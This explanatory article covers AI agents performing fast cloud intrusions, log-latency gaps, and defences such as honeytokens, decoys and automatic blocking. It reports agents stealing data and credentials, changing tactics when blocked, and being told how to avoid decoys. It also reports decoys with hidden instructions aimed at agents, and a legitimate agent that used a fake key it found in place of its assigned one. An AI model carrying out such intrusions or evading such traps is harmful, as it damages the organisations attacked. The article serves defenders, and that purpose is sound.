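If a thief uses a credential before its owner revokes it, the owner can still limit the damage by noticing the intruder and cutting off their access. This requires the intruder's actions to appear in a log, a program to raise an alarm, and a person or another program to respond. The agent that reached a cloud vault in five minutes may have finished before its first action appeared in a log.

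### How fast intruders move

Intrusions were getting faster before agents took part in them. The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine they control to another on the same network. The average in its 2018 report was 1 hour 58 minutes. For 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) gave an average of 29 minutes for criminal groups and a fastest case of 27 seconds. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, later described the 27-second case as "human speed with better tools" (Columbus, 2026, *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete*).

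Several of the agent cases are faster than the 2025 average. Amazon's CJ Moses said an agent completed a whole attack on one of the company's decoy servers in 12 minutes 42 seconds in July. ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring, describes a 2026 cloud breach in which AI moved between systems and gained higher permissions in under eight minutes. At an Argentine healthcare organisation, security controls blocked an agent's first attempt, and the agent changed tactics 29 seconds later. After another 17 minutes it had taken five password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords) from the server that checks the network's logins.

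Besides moving through each stage faster, attackers can run several stages at once. ExtraHop describes an attacker in July who ran four workflows simultaneously, covering stages that people normally work through in order. Defenders who miss an intruder at one stage have often caught them at the next, but this is harder when the stages overlap.

Companies choose which cases to publish, and a decoy is easier to attack than most real systems. Agent intrusions also still seem uncommon. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers counted 26 in 30 days, though this leaves out any that looked like ordinary hacking. But by October, CrowdStrike had already recorded three times as many in the second half of 2026 as in the first.

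### How long the logs take to arrive

Cloud providers record what each account does, but the records take time to reach the customer. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, the service that logs requests to Amazon's cloud delivers its logs an average of about five minutes after a request, though AWS doesn't guarantee this. Microsoft's Azure documentation for China gives a range of 30 seconds to 20 minutes for the equivalent logs. Audit records for the main Microsoft 365 services take longer. Since 2022 Microsoft has told customers that they typically become available after 60 to 90 minutes, as quoted in michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data*.

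Monitoring tools then add their own delay. According to Secureworks' *Office 365 and Azure Data Availability*, these tools collect logs on a schedule, deliberately lag slightly to avoid missing late records, and need more minutes to transfer and index the data. Panther, which sells alerting software, told a customer that their delay of about 15 minutes between an AWS event and the alert was within reasonable limits.

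Providers and customers can shorten some of these delays. According to Tracebit, which sells decoys, AWS used to quote a delay of 15 minutes for its logs and lowered the figure to about five minutes in March 2023. Tracebit's software processes an event within seconds of receiving it, so most of its delay is the wait for AWS. AWS also offers other ways to receive events.

The table lists these delays beside the intrusion times, but the times don't all start at the same moment. Breakout time, for example, starts when the intruder gets in, while a log's delay starts with each action.

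| Time | What had happened | Whose time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | An agent was taking data from a cloud vault | Attacker | Microsoft |
| About 5 minutes | An average AWS log had arrived | Defender | AWS |
| Under 8 minutes | AI had moved between systems and gained permissions | Attacker | ExtraHop |
| 12 minutes 42 seconds | An agent had completed an attack on a decoy server | Attacker | Amazon, in Columbus |
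| About 15 minutes | An event on AWS had produced an alert | Defender | Panther |
| 29 minutes | The average criminal intruder had reached another machine | Attacker | CrowdStrike |
| 60 to 90 minutes | A Microsoft 365 audit record had become available | Defender | Microsoft, in michev.info |
| 72 minutes | Data theft had begun in the fastest cases that Unit 42 investigated | Attacker | Unit 42, in Columbus |

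### Which steps can't wait for a person

CrowdStrike used to recommend that security teams detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and repair the damage in 60. Meyers now calls this rule "kind of dead". A team that used all the time the rule allows would still be working half an hour after the average criminal had reached a second machine.

The best public record of a real response to agents comes from the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a non-profit whose volunteers warn organisations about security flaws. On 21 September, attackers got into its ticketing system through two flaws that weren't publicly known, so no available fix would have kept them out. DIVD says AI agents ran the rest of the attack. An agent gained full control of the system within seconds, stole data and moved on to other services, according to Paganini (2026), in *AI Agent Chains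 Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds*.

DIVD detected the intrusion in 19 minutes, began responding after 19 hours, and needed nine more hours to contain the attack. Instant detection would have shortened the total time by about 1%. A company with security staff on duty would have been faster, because DIVD's volunteers had to gather in person. But the volunteers are specialists, and most organisations have nobody as well qualified.

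If a well-staffed team receives a log after five minutes and an analyst needs ten more to investigate, the first human decision comes 15 minutes after the intruder's first suspicious action. That would be in time to interrupt the average criminal, but too late for the vault theft or the attack on Amazon's decoy. To stop intrusions as fast as those, defenders need a program to make the first block. People can then work out what the intruder saw and decide which credentials to replace and whom to notify. Those tasks require judgement, and a few hours' delay does less harm once the intruder has lost access.

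### Honeytokens as an alarm

A program that blocks accounts needs a reliable alarm. Honeytokens provide one, and defenders can plant them inside their own systems as well as on public sites. Bourke and Grzelak, in *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, describe a system that the software company Atlassian built to spread fake AWS keys widely. They suggest putting the keys on employees' computers, in server settings and in private repositories. Each key has a rule that denies every action, so a thief who tries it gets only an error message. The attempt also triggers an alert that includes where the key was placed, so the owner knows which machine or repository the thief has reached.

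Honeytokens cause few false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. An alarm for unusual behaviour is much less likely to mean an intrusion, since staff often log in from new places or download more files than usual.

Decoy keys also work well against attackers who try everything they find. If an intruder finds ten keys, two of them decoys, and can't tell them apart, trying three at random carries a 53% chance of setting off the alarm, and trying all ten is certain to set it off. Checking another key takes an agent almost no effort, so it has little reason to stop at three. Scripts can also give an attacker away by trying everything. Bourke and Grzelak saw most thieves try one or two actions with a key, while a minority used scripts that attempted every action the key might allow.

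Bourke and Grzelak add that intruders who learn about the decoys get nervous and may leave real credentials alone. They give no measurements of this, and a criminal running an agent against thousands of companies may not mind setting off an alarm at one of them.

A fake AWS key doesn't speed up detection, because the alert still depends on AWS's logs, but a decoy on a system the defender controls can trigger an alert immediately.

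### Do agents fall for decoys?

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested small AI agents on a mock service that held invented records. In the first study, a debugging page exposed a real key, and decoys elsewhere offered fake ones. An agent that already has a working key has no reason to keep looking, and in both sessions with decoys the agent ignored them, took the real key and copied the records in six requests.

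Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a different model and put the decoy where the real key had been.

| Set-up | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the system blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The page exposed a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page was closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page offered a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the page prevented the theft as well as the decoy did, but only the decoy could identify the attacker. These results come from one simple target and models far weaker than the best available to attackers, and the agents were told where to look. With only 20 sessions per set-up, the true success rate against a closed page could be as high as 16%.

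Tracebit's tests on a replica cloud account seem to contradict this, because traps stopped most of the agents' attacks there. The results probably differ because Tracebit left the real weaknesses open, and some of its traps misled the agents about them. Traps can therefore protect an organisation that hasn't fixed everything, but they add little protection to a weakness that the owner has already closed.

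The placement and design of decoys seem to matter a great deal. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) summarises two other systems. AgentTrap, which places decoys beside a real weakness, cut attackers' success only from 95.8% to 79.2%. AgentSnare leaves a trail of clues leading to a decoy machine, and agents given three attempts at each of 15 tasks never exploited the real target. The tests differed, so the results don't show how much better the trail works, but they fit Ghifiardi's finding that agents pass by decoys that aren't in their way.

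Attackers can also instruct agents to avoid decoys. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites a study in which instructions could make agents good at spotting decoy servers, and *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes researchers who let attacking agents skip suspected decoys. Attackers can easily add such instructions, so tests on agents that don't expect decoys probably overstate how well decoys will work once they are common. But an agent that avoids everything suspicious will sometimes avoid real credentials too, as Bourke and Grzelak expected of people.

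Some decoys contain hidden instructions meant to confuse an agent or make it reveal itself. *Say Shibboleth* points out that AI developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, so these decoys may stop working when attackers change models. Plain fake keys avoid this problem because they don't rely on hidden instructions.

Defenders can make decoys harder to recognise by fitting them to their surroundings. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a program that builds an organisation's own details, such as its domain and service names, into fake credentials. Weinberg generated 32 decoys this way and 32 from generic templates, then scored their believability from 0 to 1. The tailored decoys averaged 0.78 and the generic ones 0.58.

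The paper also reports that human acceptance rose from 6.2% to 100%, but no person examined the decoys. The 100% is the share of decoys that scored at least 0.65 on Weinberg's own formula. Decoys score higher on that formula if they contain the organisation's terms, which PHANTOM inserts, so the tailored decoys were almost certain to do better. Weinberg also simulated the scanners and tested no AI agents. Tailoring decoys is still a sensible idea, and a researcher could test it by planting tailored and generic decoys on a practice network and counting how often agents use each.

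### Automatic responses and false alarms

A program responding to an alarm can suspend the account, which stops everything the account does, including legitimate work. It can instead limit the account's permissions, which blocks the most dangerous actions while letting legitimate work continue, roughly as AWS does with leaked keys. The program can also end the current session, but an intruder who still has the password can log in again.

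Such responses can be very fast. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a program attacked a decoy login page, and within 303 milliseconds the system began refusing the program's requests, even though the program held a valid key. A legitimate user of the same service completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single run on one small cloud machine, and the response was so fast because the decoy alerted the access-control system directly. An alarm that had to wait for AWS's logs would have taken about a thousand times as long.

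Automatic blocking is worthwhile if the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds the expected cost of blocking people by mistake. If q is the share of alarms that are real, L the loss that a block prevents when the alarm is real, and F the cost of a mistaken block, then q × L must exceed (1 − q) × F, or equivalently q > F / (F + L).

In an invented example, blocking a real intrusion prevents a loss of $50,000 and a mistaken block costs $500, so automatic blocking pays if at least 1% of alarms are real. A program that checks 100,000 logins a day for unusual behaviour and wrongly flags one in a thousand raises about 3,000 false alarms a month. If the company has one real intrusion a month, far fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, and automatic blocking would cost more than it saves. If the intruder also triggers a honeytoken, and employees trigger it by accident once a month, half of its alarms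 are real, which is well above the 1% needed to justify blocking.

Automatic suspension is harder to justify when the account runs something essential. If suspending a payroll system by mistake costs $100,000, at least two-thirds of the alarms would have to be real for suspension to be worthwhile, and even the honeytoken's alarms are not that reliable. Limiting the account for 15 minutes while somebody checks might cost only $5,000 if the alarm is false, so it would be worthwhile if at least 9% of the alarms were real. A company can therefore automate more of its responses if they are reversible.

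AI could make honeytoken alarms less reliable. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. In another, the legitimate agent saw the fake key but did not use it. Companies that give their own agents access to internal systems should expect some of these mistakes, which is a reason to make blocks short rather than permanent. They also need a reliable way to tell users apart, because blocking a network address can cut off everyone who shares it.

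### Are agents easier to notice?

Meyers says a person at a keyboard issues dozens of commands an hour and an agent about 1,500. The agent on Amazon's decoy was slower but still much faster than a person, with 94 recorded events in under 13 minutes, or about 440 an hour. AWS sells a feature that flags unusual activity in an account, but it covers only requests that manage the account, so it may not flag someone copying large numbers of files.

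An attacker can slow an agent down to hide it. At Meyers's rate, an agent issues 125 commands in five minutes, but at 30 an hour the same commands would take more than four hours, which is long enough for a person to respond. Defenders who watch for bursts of activity can therefore force attackers to choose between speed and stealth.

The evidence that defenders notice intrusions is mixed. A basic commercial detection system missed AISI's agents entirely, and the ConnectWise attackers switched from noisy password guessing to stolen credentials. DoorDash, however, detected an attack that used automated AI tools and said that passwords and payment card data remained secure (Jones, 2026, *DoorDash uncovered cyberattack that employed automated AI tools*).

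Traffic volume will probably become a weaker clue as companies use more agents of their own, which also work quickly and at all hours. Columbus suggests that security teams measure how quickly they can shut down their own agents, which is useful for any company whose agents hold powerful credentials.

### Do defenders gain as much from agents?

Defenders have some advantages over attackers, since they can give an agent their own source code, settings and account lists, and run it every night without hiding it. But they also have to fix the problems it finds without breaking anything.

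Companies that sell defensive agents focus on sorting and prioritising. GitGuardian argues that finding leaks is now manageable and that the hard part is deciding which ones belong to a customer and are serious enough to act on. In its product, one agent makes a first assessment and passes the most promising leaks to a second agent. Only the second agent can confirm that a leak is the customer's, and a person still closes every case.

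Microsoft launched a set of defensive agents in July, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Targets AI-Era Threats with Project Perception and Stronger Agent Security* (2026). Pulapaka (2026) says in *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* that they can turn one article about a threat into checks for exposures, new detection rules and a ranked list of fixes. If this works, it could save a security team days of preparation after each new warning, but it would not speed up the response to an intrusion under way.

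In the CRN interview *Microsoft's Rob Lefferts On Rise Of AI Attacks*, Lefferts described the containment of live attacks as an "automated, machine-speed process." There seem to be no independent tests of how often Microsoft's or GitGuardian's agents are right.

The best independent evidence comes from AISI, which searched its own platform and found a real weakness cheaply, but needed experienced engineers to rule out false reports. Defenders therefore gain about as much as attackers from finding weaknesses, but less from the steps that follow. The gap should narrow for problems that a program can fix and test by itself, such as an unused key, and last longest where a fix might break an old system.

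### Organisations with nobody watching

These defences depend on somebody receiving the alarm. A dental practice or a five-person supplier may have no security staff, and an alert that arrives early on Saturday may go unread until Monday. Many small firms don't collect logs at all, so they can't accurately answer surveys about attacks. ExtraHop found that 40% of organisations said attackers had targeted them with AI-enhanced attacks, but a firm that monitors nothing wouldn't know.

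Attackers are already using agents against organisations of this kind. The campaign in Argentina compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations, and CrowdStrike learned how it worked only because the attacker had left their own files open to the internet.

Automatic blocking helps small firms most because they have nobody to do it by hand, but its mistakes can also hurt them more. A large company can restore a wrongly suspended account in minutes, while a small one may lose a day's business waiting for an outside technician. A few honeytokens suit a small firm better than a system that raises alarms every day, provided the alerts go to somebody who can act on them, such as the firm's IT supplier. But that supplier may have only a handful of staff for fifty customers, so an agent that attacks several customers on the same night could overwhelm it.
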